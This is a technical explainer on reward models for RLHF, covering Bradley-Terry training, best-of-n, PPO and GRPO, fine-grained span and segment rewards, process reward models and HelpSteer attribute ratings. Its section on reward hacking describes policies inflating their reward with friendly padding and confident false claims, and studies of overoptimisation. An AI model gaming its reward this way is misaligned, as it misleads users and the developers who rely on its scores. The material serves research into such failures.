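# Fine-Grained, Multi-Objective and Uncertainty-Aware Reward Models

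## The scalar Bradley-Terry reward model and what it discards

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt, and the score stands in for a person's judgment. Developers train it on judgments made by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train a language model on responses that nobody has judged. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

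Language models need this stand-in because pretraining fits them to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different aim from answering a user well. Nobody can write down a training formula for many things users want, such as a humorous response, an example from *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024). But people can say which of two responses they find funnier, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such choices into a training signal. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became a standard stage in training chat assistants.

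The scalar reward model, the most common kind, gives each response one score and learns to do so from choices between two responses. Other designs try to learn more from people by scoring parts of a response (fine-grained), scoring several qualities separately (multi-objective), or estimating how far a score may be off (uncertainty-aware). All of them modify the scalar model, so it helps to know how that model works and what information it throws away.

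### From choices to a loss function

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method that later work built on. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for fine-tuning GPT-3. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The team then trained the fine-tuned model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

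Training recipes have grown since then, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training. In mathematics, developers often replace the learned reward with an automatic check of the answer. They still use learned reward models where no such check exists, and the last stage of DeepSeek's R1 recipe combines both kinds of reward.

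Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. One response is short and accurate, giving about 70 °C and citing the lower air pressure. The other is longer and friendlier. It calls the question a fun one, gives the same 70 °C, explains that thin air presses less on the water, adds that pasta therefore cooks faster on the summit, and wishes the user a good trip. The pasta claim is false, since cooler water cooks pasta more slowly. An annotator picks the friendlier response. The reward model learns from the resulting record, which contains the prompt, the two responses and one bit indicating which response the annotator preferred.

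To learn from that bit, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, it sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ gives the second form, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the warm answer has reward 2 and the terse one reward 1, the model predicts that an annotator picks the warm one with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 means about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.88.

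The loss follows by maximum likelihood. If the choices are independent given the rewards, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, each comparison then contributes

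$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

For the Everest pair, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the terse answer, the loss would be 1.31, and the gradient would be 2.7 times as large and push the two scores toward the opposite order. The procedure is just logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it.

The reward model is usually a language model whose word-predicting output layer is replaced by a small linear layer. That layer maps the internal state at the last token of the response to a single number. Developers commonly train for only one pass over the data because these models overfit quickly. Ouyang's team found that even a single pass caused overfitting when they shuffled the pairs from each ranking into the dataset separately. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

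### Scores for different prompts are not comparable

Adding 5 to both rewards in the example gives the warm answer 7 and the terse one 6. The difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73. No one could tell the original scores from the new ones using comparisons between the two answers.

The constant may also differ from prompt to prompt. Let $f(x)$ be any function of the prompt and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so $f(x)$ cancels in the difference between their rewards, and $r'$ fits every dataset exactly as well as $r$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats $r$ and $r'$ as equivalent and proves that they also lead to the same optimal policy when training penalises departure from a reference model, as it usually does.

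So if an answer about Everest scores 7 and an answer about tax law scores 2, the Everest answer is not necessarily better. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an open dataset of rated responses from NVIDIA, makes this point when comparing its approach with Bradley-Terry training. Developers often shift all the scores by the same amount. Ouyang's team, for instance, added a bias so that the scores of their contractors' own answers averaged 0. This shift changes the overall average but leaves each prompt's own constant in place, so the comparisons provide no basis for a rule such as "drop every response that scores below 3".

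### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of scores for the same prompt matters. Larger $n$ means stronger selection. Researchers measure this strength by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of a response's probability after optimisation to its probability before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives a divergence of 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

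Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the tokens of that response more probable if the score beats the forecast of a second network, the value function. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy. For RLHF, developers also subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises

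$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also discourages the policy from producing one high-scoring answer over and over.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use a value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's constant. Dividing by the standard deviation discards more information, because it also removes the scale. In a group of two, rewards of 2 and 1 become +1 and −1, and so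 do rewards of 1.51 and 1.49. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains that GRPO puts the KL term in the loss rather than in the reward. Some recent work on mathematical reasoning drops the term, as *AgentMath* (2025) does to encourage exploration.

### Reward hacking and the gold reward model

All three procedures search for high-scoring responses, some of which score high only because the reward model is wrong about them. If annotators often pick warm answers and miss an occasional false sentence, a policy can gain reward by adding friendly padding and confident extra claims. In reward hacking, or overoptimisation, the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to represent stalls or falls.

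Observing this directly would require fresh human judgments at every stage of training, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

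The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. (This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty above.) The formula was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and held when later tested up to $n = 60{,}000$. Under PPO, the gold score followed a similar formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not raise the gold score available at a given divergence, though this result may depend on the experimental settings.

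Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with current models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. On this formula, raising $K$ above $\log M$ adds no further gain, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the achievable gain by only 1.4.

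Under the proof's assumptions, richer labels do not get around this limit. The upper bound depends on how many responses the annotators compared, so it would hold even if every label revealed the exact reward of both responses. But the proof also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label on one carries no information about another. Real reward models generalise from one text to the next, and richer labels would have to justify their cost through that generalisation.

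Gold-reward experiments don't capture disagreement between people who want different things, because the gold model is itself a scalar model with a single, consistent set of preferences. Aouad and colleagues did test noisy labels, which they sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, but this only adds random noise around those same preferences.

### What the single label leaves out

The annotator's choice of the warm answer applies to the whole text, so training the reward model on it raises the score of a response that includes the false pasta sentence, and nothing marks that sentence as the weak part. Policy training has the same problem because GRPO gives every token in a response the same standardised reward. If the warm answer scores well, the pasta sentence is reinforced as much as the correct temperature. Other comparisons may correct this in time if annotators notice falsehoods often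 enough that the answers containing them lose.

The label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred a response, which may have been for its explanation, its greeting or just its length. The HelpSteer2 paper warns that reward models trained on binary choices can mistake length for quality, since longer answers do tend to be more helpful. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generative reward models, which critique both responses before choosing one, make the right choice for the wrong reason. It did this by comparing their critiques with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro paired a flawed critique with a correct choice in 26% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%. These rates are approximate, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the comparing, including for its own critiques, and had been validated in that role on only 49 samples.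 Such mismatches are plausible, since a guess between two responses is right half the time.

A bare choice also fixes a trade-off between qualities. Ouyang's team told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Under the second instruction, a labeller might well pick the terse Everest answer. A scalar model trained on choices made under the first instruction has no setting that would switch it to the second set of priorities.

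InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and a separate group of labellers 77%, which is respectable for open-ended questions but leaves roughly one comparison in four in dispute. A predicted probability of 0.73 for the warm answer could mean that every annotator wavers and picks it about three times in four, or that 73% of people always want it and the rest, perhaps those who cook at altitude, never do. If the data do not record who made each choice, the Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases. Researchers call such unrecorded influences on a judgment hidden context, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that scalar training then amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count.

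Wavering and disagreement are both aleatoric uncertainty, meaning spread in the judgments themselves. Ten thousand more labels on the Everest pair would make the estimated share more precise without removing the split. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data can reduce it. Suppose the same question is asked in a language that was missing from the comparisons. The network will still return two numbers, and they may again be 2 and 1, but now there is very little data behind the 0.73. Chaudhari and colleagues describe how a network trained on limited feedback assigns wrong rewards to inputs unlike its training data. A scalar score doesn't show when this happens. *RewardUQ* (2026) addresses this gap by comparing methods for estimating such uncertainty.

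Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which differs from ranking responses correctly. Across the pairs where a calibrated reward model gives the favoured response a probability of 0.73, annotators choose that response about 73% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. Gao and colleagues had to recalibrate their proxies because the gold labels recorded every narrow win as certain. They rescaled the scores, which changes the probabilities but not any best-of-n choice. Good calibration over a whole test set is also weak evidence that the probabilities are reliable on any one unfamiliar prompt, since errors on rare prompts barely change the average.

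### The case for the scalar model

The InstructGPT results (Ouyang et al.) suggest that the scalar model works reasonably well despite these gaps. Its reward models even carried over to new labellers. When trained on four groups of labellers and tested on a fifth, they were 69.6% accurate, compared with 72.4% on the groups in the training data.

There is also a theoretical argument for the scalar Bradley-Terry model. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which any monotonic transformation of the true reward does. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model preserves this order. The argument is strongest for best-of-n, which uses only the order, and weaker for PPO, which trades the size of the reward against the KL penalty. It also assumes that there is one true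 order to recover.

The strongest practical argument for the scalar model is that its labels are easy to collect. An annotator who ranks nine responses produces 36 comparisons in one sitting, and Meta reported more than a million binary comparisons for Llama 2. Annotators don't need a list of attributes or a consistent rating scale, and they can respond to qualities the designers didn't think to name. They also weigh one quality against another themselves, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights. More detailed labels take more work. For HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each response on five attributes. The project used about 1,000 annotators, discarded roughly half of their annotations, and ended with 10,681 pairs. Written explanations are even scarcer. The 2026 study of critiques found that most existing datasets contain only the outcome of each comparison.

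## Feedback on parts of a response: spans, sentences and tokens

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the founding work on this kind of feedback. Its method, Fine-Grained RLHF, has people mark the faults in a response and turns the marks into rewards that arrive during the response as well as at its end. Marking faults doesn't have to take longer than choosing between responses. Paid crowdworkers took about six minutes per question to mark up one answer, and about the same time to compare four answers in pairs.

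### Three error types, three reward models

Wu's team built a dataset called QA-Feedback from ambiguous factual questions, each with Wikipedia passages that contain the answer. They fine-tuned the language model T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, then sampled one answer from it for each of about 3,350 other questions. Fifteen workers checked the sampled answers for three types of error. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also recorded whether each answer as a whole left out relevant information, and found that three quarters did.

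Two workers marking the same answer seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed far more often about larger units. They gave the same verdict on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences (pieces between commas or semicolons), on factual errors for 92% of sentences, and on completeness for about 85% of answers. The team therefore scored relevance by sub-sentence, factuality by sentence and completeness by whole answer. These agreement rates are not corrected for chance. Two workers who each guessed "incomplete" at random three quarters of the time would still agree on 62.5% of answers.

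Each error type has its own reward model. The relevance and factuality models are classifiers that read the full answer and output +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. Missing information does not belong to any segment, so the completeness model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, gives one score to the whole answer.

The reward for a segment goes to the segment's last token. Token $t$ receives

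$$r_t = \sum_k w_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $k$ runs over the error types and $j$ over the segments for that type. $T_j^k$ is the position of a segment's last token, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. $R_k$ is the reward model's output and $w_k$ is its weight. The last term is the usual per-token KL penalty. The weights, chosen by grid search, are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

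To see what the formula does, suppose the friendly Everest answer from the previous section has five sentences without commas and the classifiers make no mistakes.

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Reward at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a fun question! | −1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Water boils at about 70 °C up there. | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Thin air presses less on the water. | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
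| Pasta therefore cooks faster on the summit. | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Have a good trip! | −1 | +1 | +0.2 |

The five rewards sum to 1.8. If the completeness model gives the answer 0.4, that adds 0.12 at the end, for a total of 1.92. The terse answer, one correct sentence with a completeness score of −0.2, gets 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74. (The KL term is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same.)

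So the friendly answer still scores highest, but the false pasta sentence now lowers its total, and the policy could score 2.12 by leaving that sentence out. PPO credits a token only with rewards at its own position or later, so the reward for the correct temperature, which comes earlier, no longer reinforces the pasta claim.

The example also shows a weakness of adding up rewards over segments, which is that every extra harmless sentence raises the total. Even the irrelevant greeting adds 0.2, because it contains no factual error. Longer digressions score lower, because each irrelevant clause subtracts 0.3 while the sentence gets its 0.5 only once. In practice, the trained policy's answers were only about 5% longer than those of the policy it started from.

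### Results on toxicity and question answering

The team's toxicity experiment gives the cleanest evidence for dense rewards, because little changed except the timing of the reward. GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and Perspective, a widely used classifier, scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence was added minus the toxicity after. The intermediate scores cancel when these rewards are summed, leaving the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so both policies were trained to maximise the same total, up to a constant.

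The team drew four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them, and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with the whole-response reward and 0.081 with the sentence reward. The sentence reward also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps and reduced fluency less. But Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so some of the gain may come from text that Perspective misjudges. The team tuned the KL penalty separately for each policy, choosing settings with similar fluency.

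On 200 question-answering test questions, human judges preferred the fine-grained policy's answer 61 times (30.5%) and the answer of a policy trained on whole-response preferences 49 times (24.5%), with 90 ties (45%). A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 61 to 49 about three times in ten. The fine-grained policy's lead on completeness, 39 wins to 19, is less likely to be due to chance. It also made fewer factual and relevance errors, whereas preference training made relevance worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

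Removing one reward model at a time showed how much the three depend on each other. Without the relevance model, answers grew by about three quarters because the policy copied long stretches of the passages. This raised the completeness score but lowered the overlap with human-written answers. Without the factuality model, answers shrank by about a quarter, and the share of sentences that passed the factuality check fell from 82.5% to 64%, below the 73.5% of the policy before reinforcement learning. Asked what it cost to raise the cruise ship Costa Concordia, this policy answered "approximately $2 billion", a figure that the passages give for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Without the completeness model, answers stayed concise and factual but omitted useful information. Changing a weight has a similar but milder effect. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4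 shortened answers by about a third.

### Do people judge specific faults more reliably?

Wu's team also found that the completeness reward model picked the right response from a pair 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. They took this gap as support for the view that judging overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than judging a specific fault.

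The two models were tested on different data, though. The preference model had to predict human choices, while the completeness model was tested on pairs produced by a program. The program matched each part of a worker's corrected answer to the most similar sentence in the passages, did the same for four sampled responses, and ranked the responses by how well their passage sentences overlapped with those of the corrected answer. A fixed matching rule may well be easier for a network to learn than human choices, however consistent the people are. A fair comparison would test both kinds of reward model on the same human choices.

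The whole-response policy in Wu's experiment was clearly learning from a weak reward model, with an accuracy of 57.2%. InstructGPT's reward models were right about 70% of the time, though on a different task. Beating this policy is therefore weaker evidence for fine-grained rewards than beating one trained with a good reward model would be.

### Human span feedback on a larger model

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected similar feedback for Llama-3.1-8B, which is roughly ten times the size of GPT-2 large or T5-large. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in two long responses, ticked reasons for each highlight, and chose the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than just choosing, presumably because careful reading takes most of the time either way.

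The team used the highlights without training a reward model. Llama rewrote each disliked span in turn, producing a chain of versions, and the team then trained Llama directly to prefer each version to the one before. Based on human judges' choices, this model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between responses. That 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, although its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points.

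Pairing only the first version with the last gave 1612, a difference that was not statistically significant. So most of the benefit came from using the highlights as editing instructions, with little evidence that learning from each edit separately added much. The study was small, with 277 annotated responses and 40 prompts in the human evaluation. CH-Wang's team say they don't know whether the method would help frontier models.

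Many researchers have instead looked for dense rewards that need no human span labels. Nikulkov (2026) argues in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that such labels cannot scale to the volume of data in modern training.

### Learning segment rewards from whole-response choices

Ordinary preference data can train a model that scores segments, if the loss combines the segment scores into one score per response. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, averaged them:

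$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is a segment, $s_t$ the text before it and $T$ the number of segments. They put $e$ into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the usual reward. The model has to work out which segments deserve the credit from patterns across many pairs.

The team used the language model's uncertainty to find the segments. The first word of a phrase is usually harder to predict than the words after it, so a new segment starts wherever the entropy of the next-token prediction, a measure of its spread, exceeds 1.75. During PPO, the team divided each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

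Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, was trained with rewards at four levels of detail. GPT-4 models judged the answers on two benchmarks. One of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a win rate corrected for answer length.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Characters per AlpacaEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.89% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.05% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
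| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Segment rewards did best, but finer-grained rewards were not consistently better. Sentence rewards mostly made answers longer, and token rewards scored lower than whole-response rewards on Arena-Hard. On Llama-3-8B, however, token rewards scored 26.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 18.7% for whole-response rewards and 30.4% for segment rewards.

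The segment result depends on how the rewards are normalised. PPO works better with rewards on a standard scale, so developers usually subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Yin and colleagues used a mean and standard deviation that depend on the segment's position in the response. With simpler scaling or none, their AlpacaEval score fell to between 17% and 20%, well below that of the whole-response policy. A likely reason is that the reward model learned from averages while PPO maximises a sum, so if a typical segment has a positive score, a longer answer gets a higher total reward, as with the greeting in the Everest example. Subtracting the mean for each position removes that bonus. The versions without this correction did write longer answers.

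### Dividing up a whole-response reward

Another approach keeps the scalar reward model unchanged and divides its score among the tokens. ABC (Chan et al., 2024) divides it according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the final token draws on each earlier one. SCAR (Cao et al., 2025) uses Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each part of the response is credited with the change in score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose the boiling-point sentence scores 1 alone, the explanation scores 0 alone, and together they score 2. The boiling-point sentence adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is 1.5, and the explanation gets 0.5.

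Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *S2T-RLHF* that attention shows which tokens a model focuses on but is a poor guide to what raised or lowered the score. They also argue that dividing the score more finely can do harm, because a noisy judgment about a whole response gives little information about any one token. The first stage of their method replaces each sentence with several variants, rescores the response each time and estimates how much that sentence influences the score. A bargaining formula then turns these influences into shares of the total. In the second stage, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, using positive weights that sum to 1.

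The team trained Gemma-2-9B this way. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it won about 53% of comparisons with standard RLHF, lost 36.5% and tied 10.5%. Against SCAR, with a separate reward model as judge, it was close to even. The evidence for sentences as the right unit is mixed. At high learning rates, token-only rewards made early training less stable, which supports using sentences. But in direct comparisons, the full method beat its sentence-only version by a wider margin (54.5% to 35.4%) than it beat its token-only version (about 49% to 42%).

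Dividing up a score also cannot correct it. If the pasta sentence raises the reward model's score, Shapley values credit that sentence. The shares in S2T-RLHF are all positive fractions of one total, so the method can shrink the reward for a false sentence in a well-scored answer but cannot make it negative. *TokenRatio* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing token-level methods for direct preference training still fit a Bradley-Terry model of whole responses and differ mainly in how they spread its signal across tokens. It proposes modeling preferences at each token instead, though it also learns from whole-response comparisons.

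### Critiques from a language model

A strong language model can supply new information about where the faults are. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a critique of each response and then list the good and poor spans based on that critique. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to produce both the critique and the list. Each token in a good span gets +1, each token in a poor span −1, and all others 0. Longer spans therefore have more effect on the total reward. A ten-token false sentence lowers it by 10, while a single wrong digit may lower it by only 1, however serious the error.

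Wang and colleagues report that this approach beat PPO with scalar rewards on summarisation, programming and question answering. They attribute this partly to PPO giving tokens less credit the further they are from the reward. If credit shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per token, an immediate reward counts about 2.8 times as much as one that arrives 20 tokens later. But developers can choose this factor, and Wu's team found that 0.99 worked best for whole-response rewards, which reduces the ratio to 1.2.

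The reward model's span labels were less consistent than its results suggest. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens it marked as poor were also poor in the reference labels, and it missed 78% of the tokens those labels marked as poor. Yet human checkers rated these annotations as 82% accurate. This can happen if a response has many faults and the model marks a few defensible ones. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) likewise found only moderate agreement between language models and skilled human annotators on three annotation tasks, although the models made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less.

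### Making every token's score meaningful

The toxicity experiment set each sentence's reward to the change in the text's score when that sentence was added. This works because Perspective can rate any piece of text. A standard reward model, however, is trained only on its output at the final token, and its earlier outputs are close to noise. Nikulkov cut off paired responses at their midpoints and checked whether the scores there identified the better response. For most standard models they did so about half the time, no better than chance. This fits Yin's experiments, where a policy trained on segment scores from a standard reward model ended up worse than before training.

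Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, trains the score at every token to predict the final score. Let $r_k$ be the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ the final score. For each response, the method adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{ahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (r_k - \bar r_K)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - \bar r_k)^2.$$

Training treats the barred value as fixed, so earlier scores move toward later ones but not the reverse. Because the mean minimizes squared error, the first penalty pushes $r_k$ toward the average final score of responses that begin with the same $k$ tokens. The second pulls each score toward the next, so that filler words change the score little. The difference $r_k - r_{k-1}$ measures how much a token raised or lowered the expected final score. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score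 dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct ones followed.

The method needs no new labels or network parts, and it worked better on larger models. Accuracy at the halfway point rose from 48.0% to 63.5% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 60.1% to 88.9% for the version with 32 billion. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. But the penalties have to stay small. When Nikulkov used only the first penalty on Llama 3.1 8B and raised its weight from 0.01 to 1, accuracy on complete responses fell from 92.7% to 72.8%.

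In PPO, Nikulkov replaced the separately trained value function with the intermediate scores and kept the ordinary reward at the final token. With no further training of the value function, this cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. In a variant with a small trainable add-on, a language model judge preferred the resulting policy about as often as one from standard PPO (33.7% vs. 34.3% of cases). These savings are useful, but they do not show that dense rewards improve answers.

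The expected final score also differs from the quality of the text so far. If people usually correct a certain mistake in the next sentence, making it lowers the expected score only slightly. The expected score depends on who writes the rest of the response, and the policy changes during training. Nikulkov found that the scores only approximate the true expected values, with larger errors early in a response.

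### Process reward models in mathematics

Process reward models apply the same idea to reasoning by scoring each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues pioneered them for mathematics in 2023, using human labels on individual steps. Scoring works better for steps in a proof than for parts of a chat response, because people have clearer criteria for judging them. On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 after training only on whether final answers were correct. ABC's attention weights scored 24.7 with a model of the same size. A model trained on step labels scored 78.3, but it had 72 billion parameters, so the gap reflects size as well as supervision.

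### Unmarked faults, missing context and extra computation

Low agreement on spans is a bigger problem for reward models than for the editing method CH-Wang's team used. Their annotators showed negligible agreement on exact spans and reasons, but moderate agreement on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault and might well have endorsed one another's marks. Missed faults are harmless if the marks serve as suggestions for a rewrite. But Wu and colleagues trained their classifiers to treat almost every unmarked segment as free of errors, so a fault the annotator overlooked became a false label.

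Their classifiers made many mistakes. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, while always answering "no error" would have been right about 68% of the time in its training data. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly. All 20 of its mistakes that the team examined concerned background information, where relevance depends on how much explanation the user wants.

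Other faults involve more than one segment. Suppose an answer gives the boiling point as 80 °C in its first sentence and 70 °C in its third. A reward model that reads from left to right can detect the contradiction only at the third sentence, so it may penalise the correct figure. Tokens are even harder to judge in isolation. Yin's team note that Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes fragments such as "Brit" and "neo", whose contribution depends on what comes next. Wu's classifiers read the whole answer before scoring any part of it, which helps with contradictions but delays the scores until the answer is finished.

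CH-Wang's team suspect that editing only part of a response can also make it worse than the original, because its style or aims no longer fit together. Such responses would still count as improvements in the training pairs. Standard direct preference training sometimes broke down completely on these nearly identical pairs, so the team used a variant of the loss for them.

Dense rewards vary widely in how much computation they need. The toxicity experiment needed one call to Perspective per sentence, while Wu's three small question-answering models added only about 1% to training time. S2T-RLHF rescores the response for every variant of every sentence, so a ten-sentence answer with five variants of each sentence would need 50 extra scores. Temporally coherent reward models score every token in a single pass over the response.

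## Rating responses on several attributes

Annotators can also rate a whole response on several attributes, without marking where in the text each one appears. A reward model trained on these ratings returns one score per attribute. It could give the friendly Everest answer the top score for coherence and a low score for correctness. Rating several attributes takes more work than choosing the better response, so the value of the ratings depends on whether the separate scores contain information that a single score lacks.

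### Human ratings in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

Few open datasets contain human ratings of this kind, and two come from NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 responses on five attributes, each on a five-point scale from 0 to 4.

| Attribute | What the annotator rates |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How helpful the response is overall |
| Correctness | Whether it includes all pertinent facts, without errors |
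| Coherence | Consistency and clarity of expression |
| Complexity | Intellectual depth, from what any competent writer could produce to what needs an expert |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail |

Annotators rated each response independently of the others, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues took most of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Each of the 10,681 prompts in the final dataset has two responses from different sources. Three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

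The team measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises a gap of four points 16 times as heavily as a gap of one.

| Attribute | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, improved process | Kappa, final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
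| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

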